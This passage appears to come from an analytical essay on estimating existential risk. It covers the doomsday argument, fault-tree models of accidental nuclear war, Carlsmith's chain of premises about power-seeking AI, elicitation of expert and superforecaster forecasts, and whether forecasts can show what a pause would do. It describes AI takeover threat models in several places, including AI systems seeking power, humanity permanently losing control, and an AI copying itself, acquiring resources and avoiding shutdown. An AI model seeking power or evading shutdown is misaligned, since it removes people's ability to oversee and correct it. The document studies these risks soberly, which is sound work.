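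The main objection, raised early on by the philosopher Dennis Dieks, is that the doomsday reasoning leaves out the evidence of your own existence. If 200 trillion people will live, there are a thousand times as many chances for you to be one of them as there are if only 200 billion will. Counting this evidence multiplies the odds in favour of the late end by a thousand. The doomsday reasoning then divides them by a thousand, which brings you back to 1%. The two factors cancel exactly whatever numbers we choose.

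Accepting the objection also has an uncomfortable result, which Bostrom illustrated with a presumptuous philosopher. In his example, physicists have two theories of the universe, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother with an experiment, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. Philosophers still disagree about which result is worse and about who should count as a member of the group, since including Neanderthals, or whatever replaces humans, changes the numbers.

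Published results vary accordingly. Beard and colleagues found that people had used such arguments to support estimates ranging from a chance below 2.5% that humanity will not survive another 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it will not survive another century. They rate the approach "very low" on every criterion except ease of use, but accept that it might help people choose a starting credence, which matters when there is so little evidence to update on.

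Birth order contains no information about policy either. Someone could start with a 1% credence in an early end if the world pauses and a 2% credence if it doesn't. Applying the doomsday argument to both would give survival probabilities of about 9% and 5%, but the whole difference is due to the starting credences, which have to come from another source.

### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to work backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it. They multiply probabilities when several events must happen together to cause the failure, and add rates when any one of them would be enough. Engineers routinely use fault trees for nuclear power stations.

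*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree to model a war that starts when the United States or Russia wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The tree is based on the American warning procedure. When one set of sensors detects a possible missile, operators hold a conference to investigate. If a second set also detects it, they call a higher-level conference, and if confidence is high they brief the president, who has to decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles could destroy the country's ability to retaliate. The model assumes that the Russian system works in roughly the same way.

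The rate of accidental war is then a sum over types of false alarm:

rate = Σ (alarms of this type per year) × (probability that each further safeguard fails)

Suppose, for illustration, that one serious false alarm happens each year, that 5% of such alarms reach the president, and that a president would launch in 10% of those cases. The rate of launches caused by false alarms is then 1 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5% a year.

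Some inputs come from records, such as the 43 to 255 lowest-level conferences that American operators held each year from 1977 to 1983. For events that have never happened, such as a leader launching in response to a false alarm, Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the number of times the safeguard had held. After n successes and no failures, this gives an average failure probability of 1/(n + 2), so eight harmless alarms would leave it at 10%. This rule is cautious when n is small, and they accept that some of their inputs are probably too high. But they also think the total may be too low, because accidental war could start in many ways that are missing from the tree.

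Their median estimate is a 0.9% chance of accidental war per year and their mean is 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%.

Unlike the survival record, this calculation can compare policies. One proposal is for each country to keep its missile submarines far from the other's coast. That would give operators longer to identify false alarms, though it wouldn't reduce the number of them. In the model, the chance that operators haven't resolved an alarm when time runs out is e^(−w/y), where w is the time available and y is the average time they need. If they need three minutes on average, giving them 20 minutes instead of 10 cuts this chance from 3.6% to 0.13%. Another proposal is for each country to lower its alert level half the time, without revealing when.

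| Policy | Median chance of accidental war per year |
|---|---|
| Existing arrangements | 0.9% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% |
| Both countries move their submarines | 0.3% |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% |
| Both countries lower their alert half the time | 0.5% |

If we treat the medians as constant hazards, the chance of avoiding an accidental war for fifty years is 64% under existing arrangements and 86% if both countries move their submarines. To turn these into values of S(policy, date), we would also need the chance that civilisation never recovers from such a war and the risk from all other causes.

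The comparison also covers only what the tree includes. Barrett and colleagues took the frequency of crises as given, so a policy that made crises more or less common would appear to have no effect in their model. They left out deliberate attacks too. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), which Baum and Barrett helped to found, warns that nobody should recommend either measure before analysing its effect on other risks, including intentional nuclear war.

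### Multiplying premises

The simplest causal model is a chain of steps that must all happen for the catastrophe to follow. An influential early example, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), breaks one route to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises are that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%); that people will have strong incentives to build them (80%); that it will be much harder to build such systems with safe goals than to build unsafe ones that people would still want to use (40%); that some of the unsafe systems will seek power in damaging ways (65%); that this will grow until humanity permanently loses control (40%); and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplying these probabilities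 gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The chain can be used to ask which measures would reduce the risk, though he didn't ask this himself. If a programme of safety research halved the third figure, from 40% to 20%, and changed nothing else, the product would halve too. A pause might lower the first figure by 2070 and change several of the others. Splitting the 5% estimate into steps also lets a person who disagrees with it say which step she would change.

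Chains like this can easily understate a risk. One mistake is to estimate each premise without assuming that the earlier ones are true. If two premises each have a 50% chance, but the same underlying fact would make both true, their joint probability is 50%, while multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25%. Another mistake is to divide the story into too many steps. Someone who gives every step 80% because they are reluctant to go higher will get 26% from six steps and 11% from ten, even if the extra steps only describe the same events in more detail.

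The product also covers only one route to catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes another, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken economic and political institutions until a shock causes irreversible collapse, without any AI system having to seize power. Even if every figure in Carlsmith's chain is right, an independent 5% chance of this second route would raise the combined risk to nearly 10%.

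Estimates can differ widely even when they multiply only a few probabilities. Beard and colleagues describe a dispute over experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the same simple model as Fouchier to estimate the risk of a pandemic, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes. Their estimate differed from his by a factor of more than ten million.

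### Multiplying the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity might avoid being destroyed by AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems are built, their goals might give them no reason to destroy us (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). Humanity survives if any of these works, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. The paper considers a period of a few thousand years and counts a permanent loss of human autonomy as destruction.

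They illustrate the method with imaginary people. Each percentage is the chance that a safeguard works if the ones to its left have failed.

| | Scientific barriers | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
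| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Modest disagreements about each safeguard multiply into large disagreements about the chance of destruction. The pessimist's figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. One person's uncertainty also multiplies, so someone who gives each of the four safeguards a 5% to 25% chance of working gets a chance of destruction between 32% and 81% (Cappelen and colleagues print 24% for the lower figure, but 0.75⁴ is 0.316).

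Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is probably at least 5%, because a lower estimate requires great confidence in some safeguard. For example, to keep the risk to 5%, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives must believe that alignment or oversight would then succeed at least 75% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but whether such confidence is unreasonable depends on how strong their arguments against each safeguard are.

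Omitting a route to survival makes this model's estimate of the risk of catastrophe too high, whereas omitting a route to catastrophe makes Carlsmith's too low. For example, adding a fifth route to survival with a 50% chance of working would cut the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that one could add "other survival stories" but leave this to the reader.

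The overstatement gets worse when someone lists conditions that must all hold for civilisation to survive. Suppose she says civilisation must make AI safe, prevent engineered pandemics, avoid nuclear war and stop any group from taking permanent power, and gives each an 80% chance. Multiplying these gives a 41% chance of survival. But good government would help with all four, so they are likely to succeed or fail together, and the chance that all hold could be as high as 80%. And if civilisation could recover from a nuclear war, avoiding one isn't a condition of survival. A forecast can therefore be gloomy just because the list of conditions is long, in the same way that a long chain of premises leading to catastrophe can make a forecast reassuring.

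One of the safeguards in the survival stories, a ban, is a policy. The believer in alignment gives a ban a 20% chance. Without a ban, her chance of destruction by AI would be 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 27%, and with a ban that held for the whole period it would be zero. Her 21.6% is the average of these two figures, weighted by how likely she thinks a ban is. This assumes that ruling out a ban wouldn't change how well alignment and oversight work. It also counts only the risk from AI, so it leaves out any effect a ban might have on the risk from wars or pathogens.

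### Distributions in place of single numbers

A modeller who is unsure of an input, such as the 40% probability of Carlsmith's third premise, can give it a range of values, with some more likely than others. A computer then draws one value for each input, calculates the answer and repeats the process thousands of times. Barrett and colleagues got their interval from 10,000 such draws. Alex Bates applied the method to AI in a 2022 essay, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, using Carlsmith's premises as the framework. He argued that using single numbers hides how much of the uncertainty consists of possible worlds in which the risk is low.

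Suppose, for example, that the risk from AI depends on six premises, each with a true probability of either 10% or 90%, but we don't know which. If we enter 50% for each premise, multiplying the probabilities gives a risk of 1.6%. If we instead calculate the risk for all 64 combinations, the median is only 0.07% and just seven combinations exceed 1.6%, so AI is quite safe in most of these possible worlds.

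But the average over the 64 combinations is still 1.6%. When the inputs are independent, replacing single numbers with distributions changes the median but not the mean. Someone who doesn't know which world she is in should use the mean as her probability of catastrophe, because the few dangerous worlds contribute to the mean in proportion to how dangerous they are. The median is useful for other questions, such as whether it would be worthwhile to research which world we are in.

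The assumption of independence matters much more. If the six premises are equally likely to be all 90% or all 10%, perhaps because they all depend on how hard AI is to control, the average risk is about 27%, rather than the 1.6% that independence gives. A simulation that draws each premise separately from different people's estimates will mix optimists' estimates with pessimists', so high values will occur together less often than they do in individual people's estimates.

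The distribution of possible hazard rates makes a large difference to the chance of surviving a long period, even when the average hazard stays the same. A constant hazard of 1% a year gives a 14% chance of surviving 200 years. If the hazard is instead equally likely to be 0.01% or 1.99% a year, the average is still 1%, but the chance of survival is 50%, the average of 98% and 2%. A forecast that uses only the average hazard will therefore be too pessimistic, and the error grows with the length of the period.

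### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A range of inputs doesn't help if the model itself is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, what they have really calculated is its probability if their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

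Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, we put the chance of catastrophe at only one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would therefore almost certainly have been flawed.

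One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that a scientific argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers in medical databases would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish errors in the theory, in the model built from it, and in the calculation. An error of the last kind lost NASA a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If an argument has a 99% chance of being right at each of these three levels, it has about a 97% chance of being right overall.

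The test case was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. The correction always raises such tiny probabilities, since almost any other value would be higher. It can raise or lower a moderate estimate. If a model gives a 10% risk and we think there is a 20% chance that the model is unsound, the corrected figure is 8.4% if we would put the risk at 2% without the model, and 14% if we would put it at 30%.

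We can never remove the second term completely, because any argument that the first argument is sound might itself be flawed. But an independent second argument for the same conclusion shrinks the term, since both arguments would have to be flawed.

The formula also applies to differences between policies. Suppose a model shows that a pause raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and we give the model a 70% chance of being sound. If we have no idea which policy is better when the model is unsound, the expected gain is 7 points. If we suspect that a pause would then lower the chance of survival by 5 points on average, the expected gain is 5.5 points. The ranking would reverse only if that average loss were more than about 23 points. A ranking can therefore hold despite a fair amount of doubt about the model, provided we don't expect the other policy to be much better if the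 model is wrong.

### Choosing a method

Beard and colleagues rated ten methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness for policy, and found no single best method. They rated fault trees low for handling uncertainty, medium for rigour and medium for usefulness, partly because a tree can show where to intervene. They preferred Bayesian networks, more flexible diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the states of the events leading to it. These can represent a common cause, such as a crisis that makes false alarms harder to resolve and leaders quicker to launch. Nobody had yet used one directly for existential risk. Adapting a large existing model, such as a climate model, also scored well, but few small research groups have the expertise to do it.

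In their review, Beard and colleagues generally assume that every estimate describes "business as usual", with people continuing to reduce risks about as much as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect that this assumption overstates future risk because it ignores improvements in technology and government, though they add that economic growth could make global systems more fragile.

Seth Baum, who co-authored the nuclear model, replied that the ratings show a trade-off in which the methods that give the best results are the hardest to use. In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of his reply, he also points out that the review set its threshold at the collapse of civilisation, which includes recoverable collapses. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and colleagues accepted the trade-off but argued that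 researchers could easily do better on both quality and ease of use.

Baum argues, more radically, that the number is often unnecessary. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking whether the risk is large or small. He adds that decision-makers are often less interested in the result than in what they can learn from the analysis. For example, his own fault tree compares ways a war could start by mistake. Its median estimates put false alarms serious enough to reach a president at about one a century from ordinary causes and one in 1,700 years from nuclear terrorism. A government could decide from this to work on its warning systems first, without accepting the estimate that the risk of war is 0.9% a year.

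## What do experts and forecasters answer, and how far can they be trusted?

A fault tree or a chain of premises needs probabilities for events that have never happened, which people have to estimate by judgement. Elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting these estimates. Researchers have asked thousands of AI specialists and a smaller number of practised forecasters about human extinction. Some groups' answers still differed by a factor of more than a hundred after months of discussing the same arguments.

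### From a question to a number

The organisers first need a question that everyone interprets the same way. For its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people alive, and a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Neither definition matches existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent dictatorship that kills nobody but excludes a disaster from which humanity recovers.

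AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording is closer to existential catastrophe, but people may disagree about how much disempowerment counts as severe. The survey's leader says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team tested its questions by having people think aloud while answering them.

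The organisers then choose whether respondents type any percentage, pick a range, or give odds such as one in 500. Ranges are quick to fill in but can hide large differences between low estimates, since someone who ticks "0 to 10%" might mean 9% or one in a million.

Some organisers also let respondents discuss their answers. Discussion can correct mistakes and bring in arguments people had missed, but it also encourages them to copy each other, which makes twenty similar answers weaker evidence than if people had reached them independently. Finally, the organisers combine the answers into one number, usually the mean or the median.

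Superforecasters are people who have made unusually accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers to answer questions set by an American intelligence research agency, and each year named the most accurate 2% superforecasters. Those questions usually resolved within about two years, so superforecasters' records don't show whether they can forecast the rest of the century.

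### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams. They looked at other teams' arguments before settling on their answers.

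The organisers offered money for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon enough to score. For dates after 2030, they rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for persuasive explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined, and the discussion below it adds those for nuclear war.

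| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The two groups' estimates differed by about a factor of two for catastrophe and a factor of six for extinction, so they disagreed less about whether a disaster would happen than about whether it would kill nearly everyone. Several teams argued that even a hostile AI would struggle to find the last few thousand people on remote islands and in isolated tribes, and would have little reason to try. That is a good argument against extinction but a much weaker one against existential catastrophe, because scattered survivors might never regain control of their future.

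People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Knowledge of one technology can't easily explain this pattern. Some participants may have seen civilisation as more fragile than others did, or been more willing to give a high estimate for any frightening possibility.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement partly blamed the format. One had waited more than a week for replies and by then had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that written comments posted at different times were adequate for discussing such complicated subjects. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared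 with 19% of the superforecasters.

The groups also disagreed about when powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or had transformed the world just as much. Among those who replied, the median risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for experts. For extinction by 2200, the medians under the same assumption were 3% and 7%. The experts' median was then little more than twice the superforecasters', compared with about nine times for 2100 without the assumption. Only 23 experts answered these questions, and the follow-up defined extinction less precisely, but the results suggest that much of the disagreement was about timing.

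### Checking the short-range questions

By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two crude rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend.

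Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The researchers asked them how likely AI systems were to reach various scores on three tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and comprehension of long texts. They also asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

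| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached in mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached in general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached in understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The climate questions give reason to be cautious about concluding that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts in both fields expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, so their forecasts were closer on AI but further off on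 climate technology. The two groups of experts were different people, but specialists may generally expect too much of their own subject, and this may have happened to help them on AI.

The institute also checked whether the participants who did best on the resolved questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so short-range accuracy has not yet helped identify a better estimate of survival.

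Our survival since 2022 is also weak evidence about which group was right. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the experts' 6% risk of extinction is about 0.08% a year and the superforecasters' 1% is about 0.013%. The chance of surviving the first three years is then 99.76% on the experts' figure and 99.96% on the superforecasters', so our survival favours the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.002. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that accuracy feedback on existential risk comes too slowly for ordinary forecasting contests to work.

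### Two groups try to find out why they disagree

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes the institute's second attempt, in April and May 2023, as an adversarial collaboration. This is a project in which people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. There were 22 participants. The "concerned" group, all experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

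The participants looked for cruxes, meaning here questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. One leading candidate was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants expected even one of the best cruxes to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Neither group moved much towards the other by the end.

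The two sides understood each other's arguments and expected fairly similar things to happen by 2030. They disagreed about the decades after that, including how soon AI would surpass people and whether people would notice and correct its faults in time. More information or a more courteous discussion would probably not have resolved this disagreement.

They also disagreed about which side had to prove its case. The sceptics started from humanity's long record of survival and wanted strong evidence before predicting that it would end. The concerned group thought the record was a poor guide to a world containing something more capable than humans.

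The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Some of the sceptics' apparent optimism therefore depends on the 2100 deadline and the narrow definition of harm, and not all of them think AI is safe.

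### Opinion in 2024 and 2026

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the third survey, which 2,778 people answered in 2023. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%. In the fourth survey, the median rose to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so they predate nearly two years of rapid progress.

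The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent answers from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy when it launched in November 2025. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round held in May and June 2026. The organisers described a slow world, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts then gave the probability that AI would cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

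| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid world, the median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. In the slow world, the median expert attributed about 30% of the risk to AI.

Superforecasters sometimes give higher estimates than experts. When the institute asked about a much smaller disaster, an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the superforecasters' median was 70%, the experts' 62% and the public's 35%. In the 2022 tournament, the worse the disaster, the further the superforecasters' estimates fell below the experts'. Both groups may expect AI to do serious harm and disagree mainly about how far the harm would spread before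 people stopped it.

### How wording and format change the answer

Asking for the same probability in a different form can change people's answers enormously. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, people who answered in percentages gave a median extinction risk of 5%. Those who answered in odds, after seeing examples of unlikely events, gave one in 15 million, which is about 750,000 times smaller.

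The answer in odds isn't obviously more sensible. It is supposed to cover nuclear war, engineered pathogens and everything else, yet it is a tenth of Ord's figure for the chance that a ten-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth in an average century. People probably had no definite number in mind and were influenced by the format of the question. Percentages suggest a number between 1 and 99, while odds are familiar from lotteries, where the chances are tiny. Because the researchers changed the examples as well as the format, we can't tell how much each affected the answers.

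An employee said in the discussion of the institute's announcement that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants, since superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts had already formed careful views. A critic replied that a weaker effect could still be huge. If the format changed experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI would fall to about one in 33,000.

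The tournament's participants also saw a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. Some participants borrowed Carlsmith's chain of premises and used their own numbers. The experts' 3% is therefore not independent confirmation of his original 5%.

The wording of a question can affect even specialists' probability estimates. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or disempowerment, and others for the probability that humanity's inability to control advanced AI would do so. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median estimate was 5% for the first and 10% for the second. AI Impacts had assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain this. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the danger easier to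 imagine.

Forecasts of when AI will arrive have the same problem. Portfolio reports that researchers in the fourth survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an even larger gap in 2023, of more than 69 years. Someone who expects such AI around 2042 has much more reason to worry about this century than someone who expects it around 2098, yet the same researcher might give either date depending on the question.

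### One set of answers, three summaries

Suppose five people put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, or 13.2%. The median is the middle answer, 5%.

A third method is the geometric mean of odds. We turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is 0.0358, which converts back to a probability of 0.0358/1.0358, or 3.5%.

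Changing a single answer shows what each method is sensitive to.

| Five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| The lowest becomes one in a million | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| The highest becomes 99% | 23.0% | 5% | 8.2% |

Changing the most optimistic person's answer from one in a thousand to one in a million barely affects the mean but greatly lowers the geometric mean of odds. A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the others said. The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which limits the influence of careless answers but also that of a well-informed minority.

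The mean is the correct probability if one of the five is right and we have no idea which. The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence better. If everyone sees evidence that doubles the odds of catastrophe, the combined odds double too, which isn't generally true of the mean. The median makes sense when some respondents may have misunderstood the question.

The method used to average forecasts can decide which policy looks safer. Suppose five people estimate the risk at full speed as 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, and the risk with a pause as 3%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 20%. A pause looks much safer by the mean, which falls from 15.6% to 8.2%, but slightly more dangerous by the median, which rises from 5% to 6%. The geometric mean of odds gives 6.6% for both. Three of the five think a pause would raise the risk by 1 or 2 percentage points, one thinks it would lower the risk by 2 points, and the most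 worried thinks it would lower the risk by 40.

Medians can also exaggerate a change in opinion, because people favour round numbers. Between the third and fourth AI Impacts surveys, the median answer doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only about two points. In the fourth survey, 51% of respondents across the three versions of the question gave at least 10%. If a few in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

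### Who answers

People who agree to answer questions about human extinction may not be typical of their profession. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many in that movement consider existential risk a priority, so some of the difference between the two groups' answers may come from how the organisers found their experts.

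AI Impacts has tried harder than most to avoid this. For the fourth survey, it wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. Its invitations to earlier surveys described the topic vaguely and didn't mention extinction, and it paid people to take part. In 2023, about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people could have quit because of the questions about risk.

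AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median in 2023 was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so the figure can't come from people who sought out the survey because they were worried about AI. But if specialists who have barely considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, their 5% may reflect a vague sense that the danger is small but real, rather than any expertise.

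Portfolio reports that the sample probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who are among the best-informed people, because those companies publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. Interviews can reach these researchers, but selection bias is again a problem. A Czech news article, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, describes an interview series by the nonprofit Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One put the chance of human extinction at about even, and another at no less than 10%. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

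*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard University, using a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate of the risk was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. People who choose to attend an event about existential risk are presumably more concerned than most. But selection may not explain the whole difference, because the organisers also changed the question, replaced free numerical answers with ranges and asked it more than two years later.

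### What the questions left open

One change at Harvard added the condition that AI development is "unimpeded", which comes closer to naming a policy than anything in the other questions.

| Study | Outcome | What the question held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction, or the death of a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | No policy |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | No policy |
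| AI Impacts surveys | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, with a date in only one version | No policy |
| Harvard event | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | "Unimpeded" AI development |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Death of a tenth of humanity by 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Pace of AI progress up to 2030 |

When a question doesn't specify a policy, the answers average over possible policies, like the forecasts of Ana, Ben and Chloe, and can hide the same disagreements about a pause. The expert panel's questions narrow the range of policies a little, but AI could advance slowly either because governments restrict it or because it turns out to be hard, and the risks might be very different in each case.

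The panel also assumed that somebody would respond to the danger. The institute found that the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some forecasters thought a catastrophe on this scale unlikely because smaller disasters would lead to protective rules first. Because their low estimates depend on such rules being adopted, the estimates should not be used as an argument against adopting them.

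AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, but did not ask them to estimate the chances of survival under each. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so changes of mind may not explain all of the increase in support for slowing down.

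In the AI Impacts survey, about half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, but only a third preferred a slower pace. Even if everyone who preferred a slower pace also saw a risk of 10% or more, about one researcher in six saw that much risk and didn't prefer a slower pace. Some of them may have thought the benefits were worth the danger, and others may have doubted that going slower would reduce it.

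## Can a forecast show what a policy would do?

Comparing forecasters' estimates of the chance of survival with a pause and without one can make the worse policy look better, even when every forecaster is honest and well informed. This is because governments don't adopt policies at random. If they pause a technology mainly when it looks dangerous, the futures that contain a pause were more dangerous to begin with.

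Anyone choosing a policy needs to know the probability of survival if somebody imposed it, regardless of whether the conditions that would otherwise have led to its adoption are present. This is an interventional probability. Most forecasting questions are instead about a conditional probability, which is the probability of survival in those futures where the world does adopt the policy.

### When a good policy looks bad

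Suppose that AI is hard to control in half of all possible worlds and easy to control in the other half, and that nobody yet knows which kind we live in.

| | Hard worlds | Easy worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a pause | 50% | 95% |
| Survival with a pause | 70% | 97% |
| Chance that governments pause | 60% | 10% |

A pause helps in both kinds of world. Governments are much more likely to adopt one in hard worlds, perhaps because frightening accidents happen there. Paused hard worlds make up 30% of all possibilities (half of 60%) and paused easy worlds 5%, so about 86% of the futures with a pause are hard. The conditional forecasts are

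with a pause: (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.97) / 0.35 = 74%

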